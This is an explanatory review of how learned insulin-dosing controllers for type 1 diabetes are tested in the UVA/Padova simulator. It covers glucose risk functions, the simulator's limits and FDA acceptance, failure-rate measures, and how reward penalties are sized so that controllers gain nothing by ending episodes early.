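# Testing learned insulin-dosing controllers in simulated type 1 diabetes: what the rate of extreme glucose episodes shows about safety

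## Type 1 diabetes, automated insulin dosing and how a simulated test works

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease must take insulin for life. Estimates of how many people have it range from 20 to 40 million. A growing number of them wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, along with an algorithm, called a closed-loop controller, that reads the sensor and sets the pump's dose. Engineers write most of these dosing rules by hand, but for more than a decade researchers have also tried to develop learned controllers, in which a computer learns the rule from recorded data or by trial and error.

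Learned insulin-dosing controllers are trained on simulated patients because it would be unsafe to let a partly trained controller dose a person. Most testing is also done in simulation. A common safety measure in these tests is the share of simulated runs that end early because glucose became extremely low or extremely high. How much a doctor or regulator can learn from this measure depends on what insulin does in the body and on how the researchers set up the runs.

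### Why the dose is hard to get right

An overdose of insulin can do harm within hours. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), severe low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. The large randomised trial that established this for type 1 diabetes found that tighter glucose control reduced the rates of onset and progression of these complications by 50 to 76%. A near-total lack of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up dangerously in the blood. Still, a controller that keeps glucose slightly high every day does harm that appears decades later, whereas one that causes a single severe low at night may kill its user.

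American clinics measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while much of the world uses millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Dividing a value in mg/dL by 18 converts it to mmol/L. A 2019 international consensus set the glucose ranges that doctors now use, and the American Diabetes Association sets a goal for each range as a percentage of the time a person wears a sensor.

| Band | mg/dL | mmol/L | Goal for most adults |
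|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | above 250 | above 13.9 | under 5% of the time |
| High | above 180 | above 10.0 | under 25%, very high included |
| In range | 70 to 180 | 3.9 to 10.0 | over 70% |
| Low | below 70 | below 3.9 | under 4%, very low included |
| Very low | below 54 | below 3.0 | under 1% |

Nearly every study of controllers reports two of these shares. Time in range is the share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range is the share below 70. The goals allow a little under an hour a day below 70 and about a quarter of an hour below 54. Both limits reflect how the body reacts to low glucose. Around 70 mg/dL, a person without diabetes begins to release adrenaline, which causes shaking and sweating, and below 54 the brain starts to run short of glucose. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, call anything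 below 40 life-threatening.

Keeping glucose between the limits is much harder because insulin doesn't work at once. A pump delivers it under the skin, and it then has to pass into the blood. *Coming of age* (2016), a review of closed-loop research, reports that rapid-acting insulin peaks in the blood after half an hour to two hours and goes on acting for three to five hours. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* (2017) reports that in adults who used a closed-loop system for 12 weeks, the glucose-lowering effect was strongest about 79 minutes after a dose. The sensor adds another 5 to 15 minutes of delay because it sits in the fluid between the cells, and glucose takes that long to get there from the blood.

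Suppose someone eats a plate of pasta and the controller has no record of the meal. The sensor reading starts to climb, so the controller gives insulin. Half an hour later, hardly any of that insulin has begun to work and the reading is still climbing, so the controller gives more. By the time all of it is acting, the body may have absorbed most of the pasta. If glucose then falls too low, the pump can stop but can't remove the insulin it has delivered, so the person has to eat sugar or, in a severe case, be given glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. People can make the same mistake. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (2020) describes users who forget a mealtime dose and take it late, after the controller has already responded to the rise. The two doses add up, and glucose can drop too low.

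One partial remedy for the delay is to track an estimate of "insulin on board", the insulin a person has received that has not finished acting. Emerson and colleagues use a simple version in which each dose declines linearly to zero over four hours, so 2 units given two hours ago count as 1 unit still to act. Another approach is to give more insulin, and give it sooner, when glucose rises fast. This helps with the delay but raises the risk of low glucose, as *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas* (2025) notes, so it needs a further safety mechanism to stop the insulin in time.

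### The devices and the two standard controllers

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin for two purposes. Basal insulin is the slow background supply that covers the hours between meals. A bolus is a larger dose taken for a meal or to correct a high reading. For example, a person might need 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and their glucose might fall by 40 mg/dL for each extra unit. Before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a reading of 200 mg/dL and a target of 140, they would need 6 units for the food and 1.5 for the correction. The carbohydrate count and both personal factors are estimates.

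A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the body that reports a glucose reading every few minutes. A closed-loop system combines this sensor with an insulin pump and a controller. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, counted six such systems with clinical approval, all of which adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. All six are "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to announce meals by telling the system that food is coming and, in most of them, how much carbohydrate it contains. People often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it.

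Leaving out the announcement appears to do little harm when the meal is small. In *The CRUMB study* (2026), a pilot trial in adolescents, unannounced breakfasts of about 30 grams of carbohydrate produced higher peaks, but both commercial algorithms brought glucose back to its starting level within four hours. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week trial of an open-source system in which adults who stopped announcing meals spent 66% of the time in range, against 69% for those who continued. When it was written, no commercial system was cleared to run without announcements. Removing the need for them is therefore still an engineering goal, and is one reason for the interest in learned controllers.

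Most approved systems use one of two older methods. One is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes the dose from how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been from the target in total over the past, and how fast it is changing. Tuning the controller means choosing how much weight each of these gets. Medtronic's 780G works this way, with a correction for insulin already given. PID is robust and easy to understand, but it can respond to glucose changes only after they begin, and it tends to give too much insulin after meals.

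Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose and chooses the insulin dose that should keep the forecast near the target. The Omnipod 5 does this every five minutes, looking 60 minutes ahead. MPC handles delay better because its forecast can account for insulin that has yet to act, and *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) gives this as a main reason researchers came to favour it. Its weakness is that the model is usually much simpler than the patient.

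Both methods are hard to improve on. Royston and colleagues report that more than 100,000 users of the 780G spent an average of 72% of the time in the target glucose range and 2% below it.

### How a controller learns from simulated patients

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step, the controller receives an observation and chooses an action, and a reward scores the result. Training gradually changes the dosing rule, called the "policy", to increase the total reward.

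*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) provides the set-up that much later work has borrowed. The controller's observation is the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 48 numbers of each. Its action is the insulin dose for the next five minutes, and its reward is a penalty that grows as glucose moves away from a safe middle value. Meals are unannounced, so the controller's neural network has to infer them from the shape of the glucose curve. The patients are simulated by the UVA/Padova simulator, in which each virtual patient is a set of parameters representing one person's response to food and insulin. The version used in the paper has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. For each one, the simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the gut and insulin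 under the skin. The controller receives only a noisy sensor value and a record of its own doses, so it cannot observe these quantities directly.

Fox and colleagues give future rewards less weight, multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. A penalty therefore loses half its weight after 69 steps, or a little under six hours, and about 94% of it after a day. This discounting is gradual enough that penalties still count throughout the whole action of an insulin dose.

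Emerson and colleagues give their controller an easier task. It sets only the basal insulin, a standard formula sets the meal boluses, and the observation includes estimates of insulin on board and of carbohydrate still to be absorbed. They use offline reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns only from recorded data and tries no doses during training. The method is attractive because the records could in principle come from a real person's pump. In this study they came from a PID controller with noise added to its doses, and each training run used about 208 days of data.

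An episode is one run of a controller on a virtual patient. Both groups planned ten-day episodes for their tests, but an episode stops sooner if glucose crosses a set limit, which is called early termination. Because the reward in these studies is never above zero, a controller can improve its total by driving the patient's glucose past a limit to end the episode quickly. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. The worst penalty inside those limits is about 402 points per step. With a discount of 0.99, even if a patient stayed at that level forever, the penalties would total only about 40,000 points, so ending the episode early always lowers the total more than continuing.

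Researchers also divide the simulated runs into three separate sets. The controller learns on the training runs. Researchers then use the validation runs to choose among the versions produced during training, and they publish results only from the test runs. They keep the sets separate because a version chosen for doing well on certain runs will look better on those runs than it really is. In a simulator, the sets use different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine when the virtual patient eats, how much, and what errors the sensor makes. Fox and colleagues used different seeds for all three sets, but they trained a separate controller for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient, so their test runs include new days but no new patients.

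### The glucose risk function

The penalty in both studies is a glucose risk function that Magni and colleagues proposed in 2007. For a glucose value b in mg/dL, with ln the natural logarithm, it reads:

risk(b) = 10 · (3.5506 · (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

For a glucose level of 70 mg/dL, the logarithm is 4.248, which raised to the power 0.8353 gives 3.348. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581, and ten times the square of that is 25. The subtraction creates a safe middle because its result is zero at about 139 mg/dL, negative below that and positive above, and squaring turns both sides into a penalty. The logarithm makes the curve lopsided by stretching out the low values and squeezing the high ones together, so a fall of 69 mg/dL from the middle receives the same penalty as a rise of 141.

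| Glucose, mg/dL | mmol/L | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 402 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 84 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 25 |
| 139 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 280 | 15.6 | 25 |
| 600 | 33.3 | 106 |

Emerson and colleagues' version of the function is the one to copy, because Fox and colleagues print it with a misplaced bracket and with 3.35506 as the first constant. As printed, their formula gives a risk of 553 at 70 mg/dL and only 86 at 10, so training on it would steer a controller towards the deadly value. The error is presumably in the printed formula and not in their program, since they also state that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280, and only Emerson's version gives that result. The wrong constant has since appeared elsewhere, for instance in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022).

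The function works as a training signal, and Fox and colleagues found that it led to fewer lows than the alternatives they tried, such as rewarding time in range. It is a rougher measure of harm, because the curve stays smooth even at the lowest glucose values and has no point that marks the patient's death. It scores 10 mg/dL as less than five times as bad as 40, although a person may well recover from an hour at 40 and would be very lucky to survive an hour at 10.

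### Why researchers count failures

That smoothness becomes a problem when someone averages the risk over time. Suppose two controllers each run for ten days. The first keeps glucose at 200 mg/dL throughout, which is poor control but would not hurt the patient in that time. The second holds it at a near-perfect 160 until the last hour, then gives a huge overdose, and the patient spends that hour at 10 and dies. That hour is 0.4% of the ten days and adds about 1.7 to the average risk, which ends up at 2.7 for the second controller and 6.8 for the first (leaving out the short slide down, which would not change the order). Time in range is 99.6% for the second and zero for the first. The second controller does worse on time below range, but its 0.4% is a tenth of what the American Diabetes Association allows, and it also meets the stricter goal for glucose below 54. A reader going by these numbers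 would choose the second controller.

Pooling many episodes makes the overdose even harder to detect. If it happens in one episode out of a hundred, its effect on the mean risk shrinks a hundredfold, and the median, which Fox and colleagues report for risk, may not change at all. Averaging also hides extremes in real patient records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) took glucose measurements from intensive-care patients on insulin and averaged them over windows of one to four hours, as researchers often do before training a controller on such data. Many of the dangerous lows and highs were missing from the averaged data.

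So alongside the averages, researchers report a failure rate, which is the fraction of test episodes in which glucose crossed a failure limit. A single crossing marks the whole episode as failed, however well glucose was controlled the rest of the time.

The usefulness of the count depends on where the limits are set. Emerson and colleagues set theirs at 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, and Frost and colleagues at 10 and 600, all far outside what a patient could safely reach. The sensor in Fox and colleagues' set-up does not report values below 40, so a low limit of this kind applies to the simulator's own record of blood glucose, which no doctor will ever have for a real person. When Fox and colleagues tested their controllers, they counted a failure only below 5 mg/dL, so a simulated patient who spent an hour at 10 would have passed.

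## The UVA/Padova simulator and what the US regulator accepted it for

A set of equations calculates a virtual patient's glucose, so the meaning of a value below 5 mg/dL depends on where those equations came from. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova wrote them and completed the first version of their simulator in 2008. Within six years, 32 academic groups had used it. Part of its appeal is speed. It simulates a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology* (2012).

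### One meal and one dose

The simulator's model consists of compartments, which are stores of glucose or insulin that empty into one another at set rates. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the model with three virtual patients who each take 5 units of insulin and then eat 75 grams of carbohydrate.

The carbohydrate starts in the stomach, which has one compartment for solid food and one for liquid. The stomach empties quickly when full, slows down, and speeds up again when little is left. The food then enters the gut's single compartment, and most of its glucose passes into the blood.

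Meanwhile the 5 units of insulin are under the skin. Injected insulin molecules clump together, so the model has one compartment for clumped insulin and another for single molecules. Both release insulin into the blood, and it then moves back and forth between the blood and the liver. The model adds one more delay step before insulin affects muscle and fat, and two before it affects the liver.

Glucose has two compartments, one for the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly (Gp), and one for slower tissues such as muscle and fat (Gt). Each minute, the amount in the blood changes by:

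change in Gp = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

EGP is the glucose that the liver releases, and it falls as insulin begins to act there. Ra is the glucose arriving from the gut. Uii is what the brain and red blood cells use, and E is what the kidneys pass into the urine once glucose is high enough. The last two terms are the exchange with the slower tissues, which use up glucose at this rate:

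Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

Here X is the delayed effect of insulin, and Vmx is the patient's insulin sensitivity in these tissues, or how much extra glucose the tissues take up for a given insulin effect. The fraction makes uptake level off at high glucose levels. The three virtual patients have different values for constants such as Vmx, so the same meal and dose produce a different glucose curve in each.

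A final compartment reproduces the sensor's delay. If the sensor lags ten minutes behind the blood and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. A reading of 80 then means a true value of 60. The simulator also adds a calibration error and random noise in which each error resembles the one before. Kovatchev and colleagues checked these errors against 56 real sensors worn by 28 people. Errors of more than 30 mg/dL made up 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones. The simulator also includes models of two commercial pumps, which deliver insulin in small steps.

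### Where the virtual patients come from

The model has 26 constants that can differ between virtual patients. Ideally, the researchers would have estimated them from people with type 1 diabetes, but detailed enough data existed only for 204 people without diabetes (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*). These people had eaten a meal containing a chemical tracer while receiving two more tracers by drip, which let researchers measure separately how much glucose came from the gut, how much came from the liver and how much the tissues used.

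The developers fitted the model to each of these people, which gave 204 sets of constants, and then calculated the average of each constant and how the constants vary together. To represent type 1 diabetes, they replaced the pancreas's insulin with injected insulin. They also changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the liver's glucose output, but left the variation between people as it was. They assumed that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults, and that adolescents are less sensitive. Finally, they drew simulated patients at random: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

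Among the simulator's virtual adults, one unit of insulin covers from 4.6 to 21.1 grams of carbohydrate, depending on the patient, so one adult needs 13 units for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and another needs fewer than 3.

Most studies of learned controllers use a much smaller set of virtual patients. *Simglucose* (Xie, 2018) is a free Python version of the 2008 model with 30 of them. A sample that small can easily miss a danger that affects only a small minority. If a controller is dangerous for one person in 50, a random sample of 30 would include nobody at risk 55% of the time, compared with 0.2% of the time for a sample of 300. Running more episodes on the same 30 patients wouldn't help if none of them is at risk.

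Xie's documentation gives no standard failure limits, so researchers choose their own, and two papers that use these 30 patients may report failure rates for different events. The package's default reward is the drop in glucose risk from one step to the next. When these drops are added up over an episode without discounting, the intermediate risk values cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last. A controller could therefore leave glucose at 300 mg/dL for a week and bring it back at the end without reducing its total reward. Fox and colleagues and Emerson and colleagues avoid this by penalising the risk itself at every step.

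### What the FDA accepted

American researchers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called an investigational device exemption, to test an unapproved device of this kind on people. They usually have to show results from animals first. In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. In April it allowed a human trial of a model predictive controller whose preclinical evidence came entirely from simulation.

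Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulated population reflects the differences between people better than a small animal study, and that it lets researchers test a controller much closer to its limits. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody used animals to design such controllers in the ten years after the regulator's decision.

This account of the decision comes from the simulator's developers, Kovatchev and colleagues. They submitted the simulator as a master file, a type of document that the FDA keeps confidential. They call it "premature" to claim that the simulator has an FDA approval label, and describe simulation as "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

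Many later papers are less careful. Xie calls the simulator "FDA-approved". *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues, 2022) also uses "approved", but correctly limits this to preclinical testing. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) makes the strongest claim, that the United States has approved it "as a replacement for clinical trials", a use the developers had ruled out.

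In 2008 the FDA accepted that researchers could use the simulator to skip one step on the way to a human trial, where doctors would be watching. The word "approved" is misleading because it suggests that the FDA found the simulator good enough to establish that a controller is safe for patients. The decision also could not have covered Xie's Python version, which appeared a decade later and which Xie offers for research only.

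Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) state in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the developers had validated the simulator, and the FDA had accepted it, "for a single meal scenario only". They add that anyone can simulate several meals in a row, but the results would not be realistic because the simulated patient's parameters never change. This further limit on the acceptance matters for failure rates because the ten-day tests by Fox and colleagues and by Emerson and colleagues go far beyond a single meal.

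### The later versions

The developers submitted a second version to the FDA in 2013 and described it in the 2014 paper. Resalat and colleagues (2019) explain in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* that the simulator was revised partly because the 2008 version underestimated low glucose. In people with type 1 diabetes, insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low. The 2013 version therefore increases insulin's effect on the tissues as glucose drops below the patient's fasting level, which deepens the low. It also adds the body's own glucagon, which limits the low by making the liver release more glucose.

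Dalla Man and colleagues also began to screen the virtual patients, rejecting any whose constants formed an implausible combination, including those further from the average than 95% of the distribution. This removes impossible patients but may also remove unusual ones who could exist, and a controller is more likely to fail on those than on typical patients.

The next version of the simulator let insulin sensitivity vary during the day instead of keeping it constant. Visentin used measurements from 20 people with type 1 diabetes at breakfast, lunch and dinner and found seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity. On average, sensitivity was lowest at breakfast, although with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) describe this version in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. It also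 has 300 new virtual patients and reproduces the "dawn phenomenon", a rise in glucose in the early morning.

| Version | Main additions | Scenario it was validated for |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First 300 virtual patients | One meal |
| 2013 | Glucagon, stronger insulin effect at low glucose | One meal |
| 2018 | Daily variation in insulin sensitivity, dawn phenomenon, new sensor errors | One day |

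*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a September 2026 review by Sun, Yang and colleagues, still represents the simulator by its 2018 version, under the name S2017.

Studies of learned controllers use few of these improvements, because simglucose is still based on the 2008 model. The commercial version that Olçomendy and colleagues used, with 33 virtual patients, has the 2013 equations but still has no daily variation. In a ten-day test with simglucose, meals and sensor errors change from day to day, but the patient responds to insulin the same way at every hour of every day.

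### How the simulator compares with real patients

Kovatchev and colleagues had checked that the first virtual patients reproduced the range of insulin needs of real patients, as well as glucose traces from children and from adults whose glucose had been moderately lowered by researchers. But Visentin writes that when work on the thesis began, nobody had validated the simulator against clinical trial data from people with type 1 diabetes.

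Visentin's first test used 96 glucose traces from 24 adults, who each ate dinner and breakfast on two hospital visits. Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as each real person and looked for the virtual adult whose glucose matched best. The matches were satisfactory, and Visentin concluded that the 2013 virtual adults are representative of real adults in a clinical trial.

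This is a fairly easy test, since each real trace has 100 chances of a match. Passing it supports the claim that the virtual population contains someone who resembles each real patient for several hours after a meal, which is useful when testing a controller on many different people. It can't show that the simulator would predict a particular person's glucose next week. A further test on 47 people, who each spent three 23-hour sessions in hospital, showed the problem with fixed constants. To fit their traces well, Visentin had to let insulin sensitivity and the speed of digestion vary between meals.

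Simulated episodes end at 10 or 1,000 mg/dL, but nobody could ethically lower volunteers' glucose to 10 or leave them without insulin until it reached 1,000. For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 people whose glucose researchers had lowered by 1 mg/dL a minute until it reached 50. They fitted a simpler model to the readings down to 60 and used it to predict the rest. Real glucose stayed above the prediction, as they expected, because the simpler model left out the body's defences against low glucose.

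Far below 50 mg/dL, then, the equations are extrapolating, and their results differ from what would happen in a real body. Glucose use by the brain and red blood cells, Uii, is constant, so a virtual brain uses as much glucose at 5 mg/dL as at 100, although a real brain would be failing at 5. In the 2013 version, insulin's effect increases as glucose falls, but the increase stops growing at 60 mg/dL, so it is the same at 10 as at 60. With enough insulin in the body, the published equations even allow glucose to fall below zero.

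It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a virtual patient whose glucose reached 4 mg/dL was worse off than one whose glucose reached 12. A fall below 5 still shows that the controller made a serious mistake, because glucose must have passed through 50 and 40 on the way down. But severe lows that stop above 5 are not counted, so having no failures is much weaker evidence that a controller is safe than a failure is that it is dangerous.

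### What the simulated patients never do

The most important behaviour missing from the virtual patients is eating when their glucose falls. Most real people take some sugar when they feel shaky or hear a sensor alarm. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves this out, so some of the failures they count would not happen to a real person.

How many would be averted depends on the size of the overdose. The person in the earlier example needs 1 unit of insulin for 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. For them, 15 grams of sugar would raise glucose by roughly 60 mg/dL, enough to correct an overdose of 1.5 units. Correcting an overdose of 10 units would take 100 grams, and the person would have to be awake to eat it. A simulator can include such behaviour. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (2016) describes an extension of the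 UVA/Padova model in which virtual patients check their glucose and make treatment decisions.

The simulator also omits other factors that make glucose harder to control in real life. Exercise can cause low glucose during the activity and afterwards, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) notes that the simulator does not model its effects. Resalat and colleagues used data from 20 people to build another simulator that does. In a 2022 editorial, *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*, Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues still called safe glucose control during exercise an open problem. Sun and colleagues also list the UVA/Padova simulator's limited handling of fat and protein, which can delay the rise in glucose after a meal.

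The equations have no terms for infections or stress, which can sharply increase the need for insulin, or for ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. A controller that withheld insulin for a day could cause ketoacidosis, a medical emergency, in a real person at a glucose level far below 1,000 mg/dL, but this would not be counted as a failure.

The standard virtual pump also works perfectly, and an ordinary test run includes equipment faults only if researchers add them. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump emptying its whole 300-unit reservoir at 150 units an hour. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was extremely sensitive to insulin, and the same fall took over two hours in one with low sensitivity. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) also recommends simulating sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and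 lost communication, which are rare in clinical trials but could be dangerous.

A simulated failure rate may be higher or lower than the rate in real patients, because some of these gaps add failures and others hide them. The direction of the error may also differ between controllers. A controller that often gives slightly too much insulin would look worse in the simulator than in life, where its users could eat sugar, while one that doses poorly during exercise would look better.

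### Ruling out bad controllers

The developers reasonably reply that a simulator only needs to catch bad controllers before anyone wears them, not predict how well a controller will work in people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a PID controller similar to one that had already been tried on patients. It gave too much insulin after meals and caused lows a few hours later, as had happened in the patients. The researchers acknowledge that different tuning might have helped, but a simulator that reproduces a known fault is useful for finding others. If it also rejects a few controllers that would have been safe in practice because people eat sugar when their glucose drops, some engineering work is wasted.

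Liventsev and colleagues argue instead that a simulator needs much less accuracy as a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms than as a model of patients. On this view, a lower failure rate can show that one training method handles the simulated task better than another, as long as both use the same virtual patients and limits, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would be harmed.

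The first reply is weaker for learned controllers than for the hand-written ones the simulator was built to test. An engineer who writes a PID rule can use the simulator as an independent check on it. A learned controller has usually been trained on the same equations it is tested on, so it may have adapted to their errors. In simglucose, for example, a patient's insulin sensitivity at three in the morning is the same every night. A controller could learn to give nearly as much insulin overnight as that patient can tolerate and pass every test, then cause a severe low in a real person whose sensitivity had risen after an evening run.

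## Fox and colleagues, 2020: counting episodes in which glucose falls below 5 mg/dL

Much of the current practice in testing learned insulin controllers goes back to a paper that Fox and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in August 2020. *Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Control* (Fox and Wiens, 2019) had covered three virtual patients, and its learned controllers roughly matched the baseline, with an average risk of 8.56 against 8.48. The 2020 paper covered all 30 patients in simglucose, reported a failure rate and came with public code. Emerson and colleagues later used the same risk function and termination limits, and *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains its baseline policy on that function. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) keeps the idea of a large penalty for extreme glucose, subtracting 15,000 points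 when predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or lower.

Fox and colleagues also showed that even a long test can easily miss failures altogether. Later papers have used their reward more often than this part of their work.

### The controller and the tests

The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor chooses the insulin dose, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given dose in a given situation. Training shifts the actor towards doses with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which keeps the actor trying different doses during training. In the tests, the actor gives the average of its dose distribution instead of drawing a dose at random.

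Both networks are recurrent, meaning they process the recent sensor readings and doses in order and carry a running summary from one step to the next. This helps them detect the unannounced meals. Each day, a virtual patient has a 95% chance of eating each of three main meals and a 30% chance of eating each of three snacks, with times and amounts that vary at random.

The actor outputs a number between −1 and 1. Any negative number means no insulin, and 1 means about as much as the patient would take for a normal meal, all within five minutes. A single bad output can therefore give a meal's worth of insulin to a patient who hasn't eaten.

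Fox and colleagues trained controllers in three ways:

- From scratch, a controller practised on one virtual patient for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or about 16.5 years.
- In the transferred version, it started as a copy of a controller trained on another patient in the same age group, and then practised on its own patient for over two years.
- With announced meals, a standard formula gave the mealtime boluses and the learned controller did the rest.

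Fox and colleagues compared the learned controllers with a PID controller, a PID controller with announced meals, and a "basal-bolus" rule that imitates a person who counts every carbohydrate correctly. They tuned both PID controllers separately for each patient to minimize risk, which made them strong baselines. They also trained an "oracle" controller that could observe all 13 of the simulator's internal quantities, to find out how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the patient's true state.

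Fox and colleagues trained each method three times per patient, using a different random seed each time, and tested each resulting controller in 100 ten-day episodes. With 30 patients, that makes 9,000 episodes per method, or about 246 years of simulated time.

### Three different limits

The paper uses extreme glucose values for three purposes, with a different limit for each.

| Stage | Limit, mg/dL | Consequence of crossing it |
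|---|---|---|
| Training | Below 10 or above 1,000 | The episode ends and the controller loses 100,000 points |
| Choosing a version after training | Below 30 or above 1,000 | The researchers discard that version |
| Final test | Below 5 | The episode is a "catastrophic failure" |

To choose a version, the researchers ran each one for ten validation days, threw out those that crossed the middle pair of limits, and took the one with the lowest average risk from the rest. (When they skipped the throwing out, nearly a fifth of test episodes failed.)

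The final test is the most lenient of the three, which is odd. A version that took glucose to 29 mg/dL in validation was considered unfit for use, but a test episode in which glucose fell to 6 did not count as a failure. Fox and colleagues chose 5 because recovery below that value "becomes highly unlikely". The test also has no upper limit, so a controller that gave no insulin and let glucose rise past 1,000 mg/dL would have a failure rate of zero, even though the lack of insulin would kill the patient.

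### When ending an episode pays

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same incentive to end an episode early that the 100,000-point penalty was meant to remove, and calls it "termination bias". A reward that is always positive creates the opposite bias, towards keeping the episode going. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that test for termination bias. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, and an algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the second and badly on the first.

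For a glucose controller, the question is when the exit is cheap enough. If a patient stays at a constant risk r, and each later step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the cost of carrying on for ever is

r + 0.99r + 0.99²r + … = r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r.

The other option is to drive glucose down to 10 mg/dL, but penalties build up on the way. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL a minute, or 10 mg/dL per five-minute step, the discounted risk over a fall from 140 to 10 adds up to about 880 points. The controllers trained from scratch had a median risk of 6.5 in the tests, so their discounted total for continuing would be about 650. Ending the episode this way would therefore be worse than continuing, even with no special penalty.

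A poor controller, by contrast, can lose far fewer points by giving a lethal overdose. If it leaves glucose stuck at 280 mg/dL, where the risk is 25, it loses 2,500 points by continuing. If an overdose drops glucose from 280 to 10, the loss is only about 890 points, because glucose passes through the safest values early in the fall. Even if glucose falls half as fast, the loss is about 1,300. Every controller trained from scratch starts out poor, so the danger comes early in training.

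Ending the episode by letting glucose rise to 1,000 mg/dL incurs a larger total penalty than ending it with an insulin overdose. Glucose takes far longer to reach that limit, and the controller loses up to 191 points at each step along the way.

### How large the penalty has to be

When an episode ends, the 100,000-point penalty outweighs anything the controller could save. But an overdose takes time to lower glucose enough to end the episode, and discounting reduces the weight of that later penalty at the time of the dose. With a delay of five hours, or 60 steps, the penalty counts as about 55,000 points.

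Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty must be to allow for this delay. They call a state irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, and they assume that the violation then comes within H steps. In their set-up, a controller that has broken a safety limit loses C points at every step for ever after. Unsafe actions are never optimal if

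C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst ordinary rewards and γ is the discount. The proof compares the most favourable route to disaster, with the best reward at every step until the violation, with the worst possible safe life.

In Fox and colleagues' reward, r_max is 0 and r_min is about −402. A single loss of 100,000 is equivalent to losing 1,000 at every step forever, so C is 1,000. The condition then holds if H is at most 90 steps, or seven and a half hours. Injected insulin acts for three to five hours, so the penalty is large enough for overdoses. It may not be large enough for underdoses, because a patient given too little insulin can take days to reach 1,000 mg/dL. The proof also assumes that the patient responds predictably and that the controller knows the patient's state. Neither is true here, so the calculation supports the choice of 100,000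 but doesn't guarantee safety.

Raising the penalty further, say to ten million, could slow learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested different penalties in a small grid world where a simulated agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. When the penalty was too small, the agent walked into the lava, and larger penalties made it learn more slowly. They derived the smallest penalty that makes the optimal behaviour as safe as possible. This penalty is larger when episodes can be expected to last longer at most, and when the agent's actions have less influence on whether it ends up somewhere safe. A penalty that suits one environment can therefore be wrong for another, and the same is presumably true of virtual patients.

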